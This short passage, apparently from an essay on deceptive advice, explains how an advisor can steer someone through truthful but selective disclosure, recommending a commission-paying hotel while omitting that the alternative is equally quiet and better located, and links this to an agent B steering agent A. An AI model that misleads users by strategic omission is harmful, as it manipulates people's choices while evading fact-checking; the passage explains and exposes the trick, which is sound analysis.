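A similar trick can work for a commercial advisor, even though B discloses its own future moves and a commercial advisor mostly discloses facts about products. Suppose a cautious traveller worries that either of two hotels might be noisy. The advisor truthfully confirms that the one paying a commission is quiet, but doesn't mention that the other is also quiet and is closer to the station.

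A fact-checker would find nothing wrong in either case, but a comparison with full disclosure reveals the steering. If B had told A its planned moves on both sides, A would have compared 2 on the left with 3 on the right and gone right.
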